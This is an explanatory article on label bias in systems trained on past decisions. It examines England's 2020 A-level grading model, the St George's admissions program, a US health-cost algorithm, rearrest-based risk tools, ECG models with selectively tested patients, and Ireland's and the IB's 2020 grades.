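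New York assigned judges to similar cases almost at random, and some judges released 85% or more of their defendants. Arnold and colleagues used the most lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if every defendant had been released. They could then compare Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, including those whom judges had detained.

A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of equally risky white defendants, even though it did not use race. Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed this gap. The gap came mainly from the model's inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential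 for misconduct, and such convictions raised the model's risk scores.

This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's theorem, which compares a more prejudiced gatekeeper with a less prejudiced one. But it suggests that the effect of selective labels can be small compared with other sources of bias, and that it cannot be relied on to cancel them.

Bias reversal probably did little to help pupils in England in 2020. Past A-level results came only from pupils whom schools had accepted onto the course, and the model made predictions only for such pupils. If a school kept the same entry rules, it had selected its new pupils in the same way as its earlier ones, so the lack of results for rejected pupils did not distort the comparison between the two groups.

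A change in a course's entry rules could have helped some pupils. If the further maths teacher had previously accepted only pupils who would get 70 or 80, and in 2020 also accepted those who would get 60, the old average of 75 would be too high for the new class, which would average 70. GCSE results would not show the difference, because in this example they are all the same. The new pupils would benefit because the school used to be stricter, but this would not help an outstanding pupil at a school with consistently weak results.

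## What have other systems trained on past decisions shown?

Nobody could compare England's 2020 grades with a better measure of what pupils knew, but investigators have been able to make this kind of comparison for some other systems, or at least to examine them directly.

### A medical school's copy of its selectors

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three quarters of its applicants based on their written applications. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so this first screening mattered more than the interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the screeners, wrote a computer program to do the screening instead. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently than people did.

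Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, and adjusted his program until its choices were much like theirs. He wrote the rules himself, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but it had the same aim. The label was the selectors' grading of an application, and the construct was the applicant's suitability for medical school. In 1979 the program and the selectors graded the same applicants, and their gradings correlated at 90–95%. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

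The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained internally that the program discriminated. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who had worked on discrimination for years, found out in late 1986, when he walked past an open door and saw Evans using the program.

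In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) says he then asked Evans to enter a half-finished application with the applicant listed as a white man, and the program scored it 19. He asked Evans to enter the same application for a non-white woman, and the score became 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the law on racial discrimination.

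The Commission found that a non-European name could put an applicant at a 15-point disadvantage and that being a woman carried an average disadvantage of 3 points. Together these make up the 18-point difference Collier saw. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. If 70% of them would have got an offer after an interview, the program deprived them of up to 42 offers a year.

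Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and only reflected the selectors' own. Its 90–95% agreement with the selectors cannot prove this. Suppose prejudice changed the selectors' decisions about 60 applicants in 2,000, or 3%. A fair program that matched all their other decisions would have agreed with them 97% of the time. A program that agreed with them slightly less often could therefore have been fairer or less fair than they were. The figure does show that Franglen's test rewarded prejudice, because a penalty for foreign names could increase the program's agreement with the selectors.

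Better evidence that human selectors were biased came from other medical schools. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get a place than white applicants, after allowing for qualifications and some other differences. Having a European surname predicted success better than ethnicity, which suggests selectors were reacting to names on forms, as Franglen's program did.

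Exam results also gave some reason to distrust the selectors' gradings. After A-level results come out, British universities fill their remaining places through a process called clearing. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reported that 37% of St George's non-white entrants had come through clearing, compared with 11% of its white entrants. Evidently, many non-white applicants had failed to get an offer at first and then earned the grades for a place. Late applications may explain part of the difference, since applicants from ethnic minorities in the 1990 study tended to apply later.

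These late entrants helped hide the problem. People with non-European names made up 12% of students at St George's but only 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so St George's looked comparatively fair. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that such percentages mean little without knowing how many people from each group applied, which nobody recorded at the time.

St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission decided not to issue a formal notice ordering the school to stop discriminating. It recommended that the national application form include a question about ethnicity, and the admissions bodies began monitoring applicants' ethnicity in 1990.

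### Health-care costs in place of health

Collier could expose the St George's program by changing an applicant's race and sex on the screen. This test would not have revealed a problem with the algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, because it did not use race.

American hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By the industry's estimate, they applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to assess a patient's need for care (the construct), but it was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care over the following year (the label), which insurers already had on file.

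The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

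The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. If $R$ is the risk score and $Y$ is some outcome, a score treats the two groups alike in this sense when, at every value of $R$,

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}].$$

With cost as $Y$, the two sides of the equation were close. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The two sides were far apart when $Y$ was the number of illnesses.

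Both results can be true because hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes can still keep people from getting care.

A simple count would have missed this problem, as it did at St George's. Black patients had slightly higher risk scores than white patients on average, and they made up 18% of the people in the programme but only 12% of the sample. But they also had an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses, 58% more than the 1.2 for white patients, while their care cost only 12% more.

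To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one had to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
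| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, while the models' ability to find expensive or sick patients changed much less.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the researchers replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. They used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict, and they never brought in sicker white patients from below the threshold. The 26.7% in the table is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

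Doctors did little to correct the scores. They could decide whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

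The number of recorded illnesses is an imperfect label too. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, and Ceccon and colleagues note that people with poor access to care are underdiagnosed. If this affected Black patients more, the study underestimated how much sicker they were, and the new label would still be biased against them, though probably less than cost was.

The mistake was to treat the amount of care that patients received as the amount they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues still accept that cost was a reasonable choice of label, because saving money was one of the programme's aims and patients with high future costs might benefit most. For an insurer that only wants to forecast its spending, the label has almost no racial bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved the model because cost reliably measures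 how much care people use.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the costs with medical records, but researchers who study crime prediction have no equivalent records, because no database lists the crimes that the police never discovered.

Courts and prisons in many countries use statistical tools to estimate how likely someone is to offend again. The tools are meant to predict reoffending, but the usual label is whether the police arrest the person again within a year or two. If the police watch one group more closely than another, they will arrest its members more often even when both groups offend at the same rate.

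The best-known tool is COMPAS, which courts in parts of the United States use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, although race was not one of its inputs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating and then not reoffend. Defenders of such scores reply that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, because otherwise judges would have to interpret it differently for each group.

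Both sides can be right about the numbers. Let $p$ be the share of a group that the police arrest again, $d$ the share of those people whom the tool had rated high-risk, and $v$ the share of high-risk people whom the police arrest again. Then the share of people with no new arrest who had a high-risk rating is

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p} \times d \times \frac{1-v}{v}.$$

In the COMPAS data that Ceccon and colleagues used, the recorded reoffending rate was 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose $d$ and $v$ are both 60% for each group, so a high-risk rating is equally reliable for both. The formula then gives false alarm rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in recorded rates can therefore produce a large difference in false alarms on its own, and we can't tell from that difference in false alarms whether the recorded rates are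 fair.

If half of all released offenders in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police arrest 60% of those who do so in the first and 40% in the second, the records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model that predicts these rates will pass any test that uses arrests. Even the count of its false alarms will be unreliable, because some of the people with no new arrest did commit another crime (30 of every 80 in the second neighbourhood).

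Crime prediction tools usually use past arrests as an input as well. England's exam model used GCSE results only to compare one year group with another, so a constant error in them mostly cancelled out. In crime prediction, the errors in the inputs and the label reinforce each other. Someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood has a longer record than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way, and so gets a higher risk score, which the next arrest appears to confirm.

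*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses British tools for predicting reoffending, including OGRS and OASys, and similar ones abroad. It notes that people often call such tools objective because two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same score. That argument holds only if an arrest record means the same thing for both people. The study puts the accuracy of the best models at just under 70%, which it considers weak given how common rearrest is. In the COMPAS data, predicting that no white defendant would reoffend would be correct 61% of the time.

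The size of the bias in arrests varies with the place and the type of crime. Police find drugs mainly on the people they search, for example, whereas burglary victims usually report the crime themselves. The bias is also very difficult to measure, according to the study. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It estimated the bias in the COMPAS data and found it similar in size to the bias in arrests that earlier researchers had measured using other indicators of criminal behaviour. The paper calls this a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that biased arrests caused the bias in the data. It also found that the algorithm increased the bias.

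That is weaker evidence than directly comparing the label with what it is meant to measure. The health-care researchers could also replace their label with a better one, while developers of crime prediction tools have few alternatives. British prisons sometimes add intelligence reports to arrest data, which may help with organised crime, but the reports can also be racially biased.

### Heart attacks that only some patients were tested for

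A model can also fail when the label is accurate and nobody has treated any group unfairly. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, which Ziad Obermeyer co-wrote, gives an example from emergency medicine.

When a patient arrives with chest pain, doctors record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks show clearly on the ECG, but unstable angina, in which too little blood reaches the heart without the muscle dying, often does not. Doctors have to thread a tube into the heart's blood vessels to find out whether an artery is blocked, and they do this only if they already suspect a problem.

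The researchers used records from an American emergency department, where doctors had performed this procedure in 2,437 visits. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither the procedure nor a stress test. The construct was a dangerous lack of blood flow to the heart, and the label was whether a patient who had the procedure then needed a stent or bypass surgery within ten days.

Three models learned to predict this label from ECGs. Among tested patients, they had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Untested patients had no label, so the researchers looked at who had a serious cardiac event, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or death, in the next 30 days. For that outcome, the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which means the models tended to give higher risk scores to patients who had no event than to those who did.

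An invented example shows how doctors' good judgement can produce this reversal. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a disease that the ECG cannot detect, but their symptoms lead doctors to test 90 of them. Another 200 patients with abnormal ECGs have a disease that the ECG does detect. Doctors test half of all the remaining patients with abnormal ECGs, but only 10 of the remaining patients with normal ECGs.

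| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 10% | 30% |
| Patients tested | 100 | 540 |
| Disease among tested patients | 90% | 35% |
| Disease among untested patients | 1% | 24% |

A model trained on the tested patients will predict higher risk for those with a normal ECG. That is correct for this group, because doctors rarely tested anyone with a normal ECG unless they had another good reason to. Among the untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are at much higher risk.

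The change of outcome, from surgery to cardiac events, might explain some of the models' failure, but a further experiment makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers trained new models on ECGs from a Chinese hospital, using a separate label for each type of disease, and applied them to the same untested American patients. A model trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery had an AUC of 0.709 for cardiac events. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 2.7% had an event, compared with 30.5% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

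The model trained to predict unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Events were six times as common among the patients it rated safest (34.3%) as among those it rated most at risk (5.7%). A model trained on all the types together was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.517. Unstable angina made up about 70% of the positive cases in its training data.

These were research models, and the study does not report that any hospital used them to treat patients. But a developer who tested them only on patients with labels would have seen fairly good results and had no reason to expect the reversal.

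### Which of these failures resembles the 2020 grades?

| System | Label | Construct | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | Selectors' gradings | Suitability for medical school | Prejudiced judgement |
| US health-care algorithm | Cost of care | Need for care | Poor proxy, in a world where access to care was unequal |
| Rearrest tools | New arrests | Reoffending | Poor proxy, partly shaped by police decisions |
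| Heart-attack models | Stent or bypass surgery | Lack of blood flow to the heart | Labels only for tested patients |
| England's 2020 model | Earlier pupils' exam grades | What this year's pupils could do | One pupil judged by other pupils' results, in an unequal school system |

St George's is the clearest case of a computer copying human prejudice, clearer than Amazon's hiring tool because investigators could read the penalties in the program. But St George's is a poor comparison for most of the 2020 calculation, which relied on grades from outside examiners. Teachers' rankings were more like the St George's gradings, but any bias within a class was probably much smaller than an 18-point penalty that could turn an interview into a rejection.

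Collier's test would still have exposed a fault in England's model if it had changed the pupil's school instead of sex or race. The top-ranked pupil at Ofqual's example school could have dropped from a provisional A* to an A if ranked top of an equally large group at a school with no past A*s.

The health-care algorithm is a closer match because its records were also accurate. Hospital bills correctly recorded that Black patients received less care, much as exam grades may have correctly recorded that pupils at some schools had learned less. But cost was a bad measure of need, while an exam grade measures fairly directly what a pupil has learned. The comparison is therefore strongest when universities treat grades as a measure of potential.

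The health-care algorithm predicted a patient's costs from that patient's own insurance claims, and changing the label removed most of the bias in its scores. England's model instead started from other pupils' results, so the same change would not have helped an outstanding pupil at a weak school.

Applicants whom the St George's program rejected could still get in through clearing if they did well in the summer exams, and many non-white students got in this way. Pupils in August 2020 did not have this option, because they could not sit an exam until the autumn, after most university courses had begun.

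## What happened when school history was dropped or teachers' grades were used?

England's reversal helped outstanding pupils at weak schools, because their teachers' grades now counted regardless of how earlier pupils had done. But nobody corrected the grades of schools that had been too generous. Ireland and the International Baccalaureate, which runs a school diploma in many countries, changed their methods in the same few weeks.

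### England's final grades

After the reversal, 97.8% of England's A-level grades were the same as the centre assessment grade (CAG). Ofqual found that the share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and the share at B or above was 14.3 points higher. The table shows how four types of school fared:

| | A or above, 2019 | Calculated | Final | C or above, 2019 | Calculated | Final |
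|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% | 71.5% | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 84.6% |

Abandoning the model did not reduce independent schools' lead in top grades, although critics had attacked it for favouring those schools. Their lead over comprehensives at grade A was 23.8 points in 2019, 26.6 under the calculated grades and 27.7 under the final ones. Their own results at that grade rose by 17.1 points from 2019, the largest rise of any main type of school. At grade C, where independent schools had little room to improve, their lead fell from 15.6 points to 10.

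Percentage points exaggerate independent schools' advantage at grade A, because more of their pupils are close to the boundary. For every 100 grades below an A, independent schools had 76 As in 2019 and 153 under the final grades, while comprehensives had 24 and then 49. Both ratios roughly doubled, so teachers at the two types of school may have been about equally generous. The ratio at sixth-form colleges rose much less, from 28 to 46.

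One possible reason is that some teachers had already taken their school's history into account. Ofqual had given schools guidance on using past results to "sense check" their CAGs. A large college with steady results could do this easily, but a teacher with four pupils had little to check against. If some teachers did follow the guidance carefully, school history still affected their pupils' final grades after the model was abandoned, and those pupils had to compete with pupils from schools that had ignored it.

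Teachers were also more generous in some subjects than in others. The share of grades at A or above rose by 9 percentage points in maths but by 22.1 in music. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) found that grades generally rose most in subjects with more coursework. They suggest that teachers may have based their CAGs on coursework marks, which are usually higher than exam marks.

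### Did the CAGs favour particular pupils?

Stratton and his colleagues at Ofqual compared the CAGs with exam results from 2018 and 2019. For each year, they estimated how grades varied with one characteristic, such as sex or type of school, among pupils who were alike in the others. They checked whether these relationships had changed more in 2020 than they had between 2018 and 2019.

Centre assessment grades were about half a grade higher than earlier results, but most of the relationships between grades and the characteristics of pupils and schools barely changed. At A level, boys' small advantage over girls with similar characteristics shrank. Pupils at schools in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, perhaps because they had more room to improve. Independent schools also gained slightly more than other types of school, sixth-form colleges gained less, and small groups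 received marginally higher grades than large ones.

Stratton and colleagues stress that all school and pupil characteristics other than prior attainment together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. This is evidence against large biases, but weaker evidence against small ones. If A-level grades had a standard deviation of 1.3 grades and teachers favoured half the pupils by a fifth of a grade, the bias would explain only about 0.6% of the variation, yet it could decide many university places.

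The finding about girls has at least two explanations. Teachers may have favoured them, or girls' attainment may have continued to improve, as it had in earlier years. Teachers also told Ofqual that boys are more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which teachers could not fairly include in a prediction.

Pupils' prior attainment predicted the CAGs slightly better than it had predicted exam results. This could be a good sign, because teachers' grades don't depend on luck on the day or on which questions come up. But it could also mean that teachers relied too much on earlier results. If two pupils had the same GCSEs and one then improved greatly, an exam would have shown the difference, while a cautious teacher might have given both the same grade. A late improver at a weak school would then have been held back by her own earlier results instead of by other pupils' results.

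### Teacher-assessed grades in 2021

The government cancelled exams again in 2021, after pupils had missed even more time in school. This time teachers judged the standard of work pupils had produced, such as mock exams, class tests and coursework, instead of predicting exam results. Pupils were assessed only on topics they had been taught. Exam boards checked samples of the evidence, but no statistical model changed the grades.

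Grades rose further in 2021, when 44.3% of A-level grades in England were A or above, compared with 38.1% in 2020 and 25.2% in 2019. The share was 70.1% at independent schools and about 39% at comprehensives. Independent schools now had about 234 grades of A or above for every 100 below, around 50% more than in 2020. At comprehensives this ratio rose by only about a third, so the number of pupils close to the boundary can no longer explain the independent schools' larger gain.

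Anders and colleagues found an advantage for pupils with graduate parents in the grades teachers gave during the pandemic. These parents may have been better at putting pressure on schools, or teachers may have expected more of these pupils. But the pupils may also have learned more at home while schools were closed, in which case accurate grades would have shown a wider gap too. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using teachers' grades alone.

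Exams returned in 2022. The exam boards set grade boundaries roughly midway between the standards of 2019 and 2021, and in 2023 they brought results close to those of 2019. Pupils who took A levels two years apart therefore needed quite different levels of attainment to get the same grade.

Ofqual had announced in April 2020 that calculated grades would have the same status as any others, so universities had to treat all these grades alike. *Predictive validity of A-level grades and teacher-predicted grades*, a study of medical school applicants, points out that grades with equal legal status do not necessarily measure the same thing.

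In principle, the university marks of the 2020 entrants could show how well their grades had measured attainment. If they did worse than earlier students with the same grades, the cause could be inflated grades, but it could also be the pandemic, during which they started university and many took their first courses online. A comparison within the 2020 intake would be more informative. If students from one type of school did consistently worse than others on the same course with the same A-level grades, their teachers had probably been more generous, unless the universities served these students less well.

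### How Ireland removed school history

Irish pupils take the Leaving Certificate at the end of secondary school, and its results decide most university places. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams, it asked teachers for an estimated percentage mark for each pupil in each subject and a ranking of the class. The original plan, which the government described in *A short guide to the calculated grades data collection* (2020), was to standardise these marks using several kinds of data, including each school's Leaving Certificate results from 2017 to 2019.

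Norma Foley, Ireland's education minister, had doubted the use of school history well before the British controversy. After it, she decided to remove school history from the model, and the government approved the change on 1 September, six days before students received their results. She told the Oireachtas (2020), the Irish parliament, that the new model still used results from the Junior Cycle, the exams students take about halfway through secondary school. The model used them to predict the range of results for a whole class, but did not base a student's grade on that student's own Junior Cycle results.

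The English model shows what such a change can do. Without any school history, its prediction would be just $q_k$, the share of grades expected from the new pupils' GCSEs, which treats every school as if its pupils made average progress. (Ireland's model was less severe, because it also gave weight to teachers' estimates.)

Ofqual's example school had done better than its pupils' GCSEs predicted. Dropping the school's past results from the calculation cuts the share of its 35 pupils due a C or better from 79.1% to 68.1%, or from 28 pupils to 24 after rounding. Across all the grades, eight pupils would lose a grade before the national adjustment. If the school's earlier results came from good teaching, those pupils would lose grades they had probably earned.

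Dropping school history would help a school with a poor record. If a school had the same intake but had never had an A*, Ofqual's model would have given its best pupil an A. Without the history, 6.5% of its 35 pupils should get an A*, which is 2.3 pupils, or two after rounding.

But a model without school history is much more sensitive to errors in prior attainment, which mostly cancelled out in the English model. If every GCSE record at the example school were one band too low, the predicted share of As would be wrong by about 10 points instead of just over 1, and the school would get eight grades at A or above instead of eleven.

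*Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020), a collection of technical reports from Ireland's Department of Education, describes three coding errors in how the country's grading model handled Junior Cycle results, its data on students' prior attainment. One was in a single line of code. An outside review found the third after officials had announced the first two. Correcting the errors raised 6,870 results for 6,100 students, according to the reports.

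### Who gained and lost in Ireland?

The Irish process lowered 16.9% of teachers' grades, compared with 39.1% of A-level grades under England's model. Dropping school history was one reason for the difference. Another was that the government accepted higher national results by leaving out a planned "mapping tool", which would have matched them to those of earlier years. Flood reports in *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* that the tool would have lowered about 58% of grades.

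Ireland still lowered some of the grades its teachers proposed. According to figures Foley gave to the Oireachtas (2020) on 16 September, 5.8% of grades at Higher Level, the harder version of each subject, are normally H1s, the top grade. That year, teachers proposed H1s for more than 13% of Higher Level grades, and the final share was just over 9%.

The Irish government published separate results for DEIS schools, which get extra support because they serve disadvantaged communities. The Journal's *Leaving Cert 2020* (2020) reported these figures:

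| | DEIS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by one grade | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Unchanged | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Raised | 5% | 3.7% |

The overall share of unchanged grades was 79.2%, according to the Department of Education's *Minister Foley congratulates over 60,000 students who will receive Leaving Certificate results* (2020). An overall share cannot be lower than the shares in both groups it combines, so the comparison probably leaves some schools out.

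Some schools with strong records did much worse than the average. At the Institute of Education, a private school in Dublin known for intensive exam preparation, the process lowered 44% of teachers' grades. Its share of H1s in French is normally about four times the national average, but in 2020 it was only twice the average, its director told The Irish Times (*Calculated grades process*, 2020). Government sources admitted that the model could miss exceptional results in one subject because it combined students' Junior Cycle results into a single score. If a class was outstanding at French but ordinary at everything else, the school's past French results could have shown this.

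In Ballyfermot, a poorer part of the city, St Dominic's College had its best results ever. Its principal, Sarah Green, argued that calculated grades reflected potential that exams miss, since some of her students have part-time jobs or a parent with an addiction. Her argument is a good reason to offer these students a university place, but a weaker defence of the grades as predictions, because the same difficulties would probably have lowered their exam results.

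University admissions did not simply shift from privileged schools to poorer ones. The share of DEIS students who went on to higher education rose from 57% in 2019 to 63.5% in 2020, but The Irish Times' *More students from Deis schools progressed to third level in 2020* (2021) described this as broadly in line with the earlier trend. Fee-paying schools also took 28 of the top 50 places, up from 23 the year before, in one ranking of schools by how many of their students entered the most competitive courses, according to The Irish Times' *Feeder Schools*.

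The model did not use students' sex, so it preserved most of a shift in favour of girls. In 2019, girls' average marks were 6.5 points higher than boys'. The Journal's *One in five Higher Level grades reduced* (2020) explains that the gap was 7.9 points in the teachers' estimates and 7.6 after standardisation. The gap had been widening for years, but this increase was too large to be a continuation of the trend. Teachers may have favoured girls, or boys may have lost the benefit of late revision. The model could correct little of either effect because it adjusted the marks of whole classes.

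Teachers also tended to choose marks in multiples of five, close to the grade boundaries. Irish grades change every 10 marks over most of the scale. A student with an estimate of 80 would lose a grade if the model took off a single mark, while one with 85 could lose five marks and keep the same grade. At Higher Level, the process lowered about 63% of marks but only about 20% of grades. Officials smoothed out these clusters of marks across each school, but a small adjustment could still change one student's grade but not another's.

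### The High Court challenge

Freddie Sherry was a student at Belvedere College, a fee-paying school in Dublin with strong past results. His teachers' estimates were worth 542 points for university entrance, but his calculated grades were worth 487. He argued that Foley had unlawfully dropped school history after the government had promised to use it. More than 60 other cases depended on the outcome.

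His lawyers told the court that draft models without school history had sharply reduced the results of some high-performing schools and helped schools with weak records. They also argued that the minister had reacted to public criticism without asking whether it was accurate. The minister's lawyers replied that the drafts were not the final model, according to *Model would have seen some Leaving Cert grades fall 70%, court hears* (The Irish Times, 2020).

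Mr Justice Charles Meenan dismissed the case in March 2021. He accepted that the government had abandoned earlier commitments but ruled that it could do so in the public interest. The choice of model was a policy matter that the court had no power to review. He also found that Belvedere's estimates were far above its results in the previous three years, so the fall in Sherry's marks was not surprising. RTÉ's *High Court dismisses Leaving Cert calculated grades challenge* (2021) reports that Sherry's grades would have been much the same even with school history in the model.

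Expert evidence in the case indicated that a school's past results were a significant source of information, and Meenan acknowledged that the government had given up some statistical accuracy to win public acceptance. He compared this with leaving out students' sex or social background, although including them might also have improved the predictions. The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process* reported Foley's own objection to using past results, which was that in an exam hall, a candidate's result is "their effort on the exam paper and nobody else's". Her new model only partly met this objection, because classmates' Junior Cycle results could still raise or lower a student's grade.

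Carolan (2021) reported in *Leaving Cert student not appealing calculated grades ruling* that Sherry did not appeal and that the decision was likely to end most of the similar cases.

Kelly concluded in *A tale of two algorithms* (2021) that Ireland's exam system came through 2020 with relatively little damage, while England's suffered "probably its greatest policy failure of modern times". Removing school history may not explain the difference, because Ireland also lowered far fewer grades, changed course before results day, and added 1,250 university places on popular courses. England might have avoided much of the anger by taking these other steps, even if it had still used schools' past results.

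### The International Baccalaureate and data protection law

The International Baccalaureate (IB) cancelled its May 2020 exams and calculated grades from students' coursework, teachers' predictions and data about each school, including past results. Its model therefore used recent work by each student, which England's model lacked for most pupils. Many students still received lower grades than they expected. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB responded that average scores were in line with earlier years, but refused to publish the model and denied that it was an algorithm.

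In Norway, students and parents complained to the government, and the data protection authority investigated. European law requires organisations to keep personal data, including grades, accurate and to process it fairly. In early August the authority issued a draft decision that the IB's grades were unfair and inaccurate, and that the IB would have to correct them. It argued that a school's name and location are irrelevant to a student's grade, and that using them could penalise students for living in an area with poor results, as the journalist Asher-Schapiro reported.

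The IB's point about average scores does not answer this objection, because an average can be right when many individual grades are wrong. The authority's argument also has a weakness, because a school's past results are relevant in the statistical sense that they help to predict how its next students will do. The better argument is that a grade certifies what one student has achieved, and facts about other students are poor evidence of that. That argument would also count against Ireland's use of classmates' Junior Cycle results.

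The authority gave the IB until 21 August to respond. On 17 August, the day England abandoned its calculated grades, the IB announced that it would adjust its results using predicted grades and coursework, as Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020) reported. It promised that no student's grade would fall. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), this at least partly met the concerns. The IB acted before the authority made a final decision, so the draft shows how one regulator interpreted the law but did not settle whether using school history makes a grade unlawful.

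### What each alternative removed and let in

| Alternative | What it removed | Bias it let in |
|---|---|---|
| England's final grades, 2020 | The limit that earlier pupils' results placed on a school's grades | Differences in generosity between schools and subjects |
| England's teacher-assessed grades, 2021 | The need to predict an exam nobody had sat | Differences in how schools chose and marked the evidence |
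| Ireland's calculated grades, 2020 | The school's past results | Underestimates for schools with unusually good teaching, and most of the shift towards girls in teachers' estimates |
| The IB's adjusted grades, 2020 | Some of the influence of school data | Optimistic predictions and unequal help with coursework |

England's contingency plans for cancelled exams follow the approach of 2021. In its guidance, Ofqual asks schools to test pupils under exam-like conditions during the course, for example in mock exams, and to keep the work. If the government cancelled exams again, teachers would use this evidence to decide grades.

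An outstanding pupil at a weak school would then have her own work to support her grade. The plans are less helpful to pupils who improve late, because a mock exam in January cannot show what they would have learned by June. Some schools may also choose easier questions or mark more generously than others. But exam boards could re-mark a sample of each school's work, which they could not do in 2020, when schools submitted only grades and rankings.

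## Can biased labels be detected and corrected without the true outcomes?

A developer who suspects that the labels are biased learns little by testing the model on more of the same labels, as the two-group example showed. Most fairness measures have the same weakness. One common measure compares how often a model turns down qualified people in each group, but the developer has to identify the qualified people from the suspect records. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it is a gap between the label and something the data do not contain.

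### The biased ruler

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, call this problem the "biased ruler" effect. They measured it on MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan came with two outlines of the tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from a computer program. The researchers treated the experts' outlines as correct.

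They trained a model on expert outlines from 349 patients in each of three age groups. They then scored the model's outlines from 0 to 1 by how closely they overlapped with each set of labels. For comparison, they trained a model on the program's outlines.

| Trained on | Measured against | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
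| Expert outlines | Automated outlines | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automated outlines | Expert outlines | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

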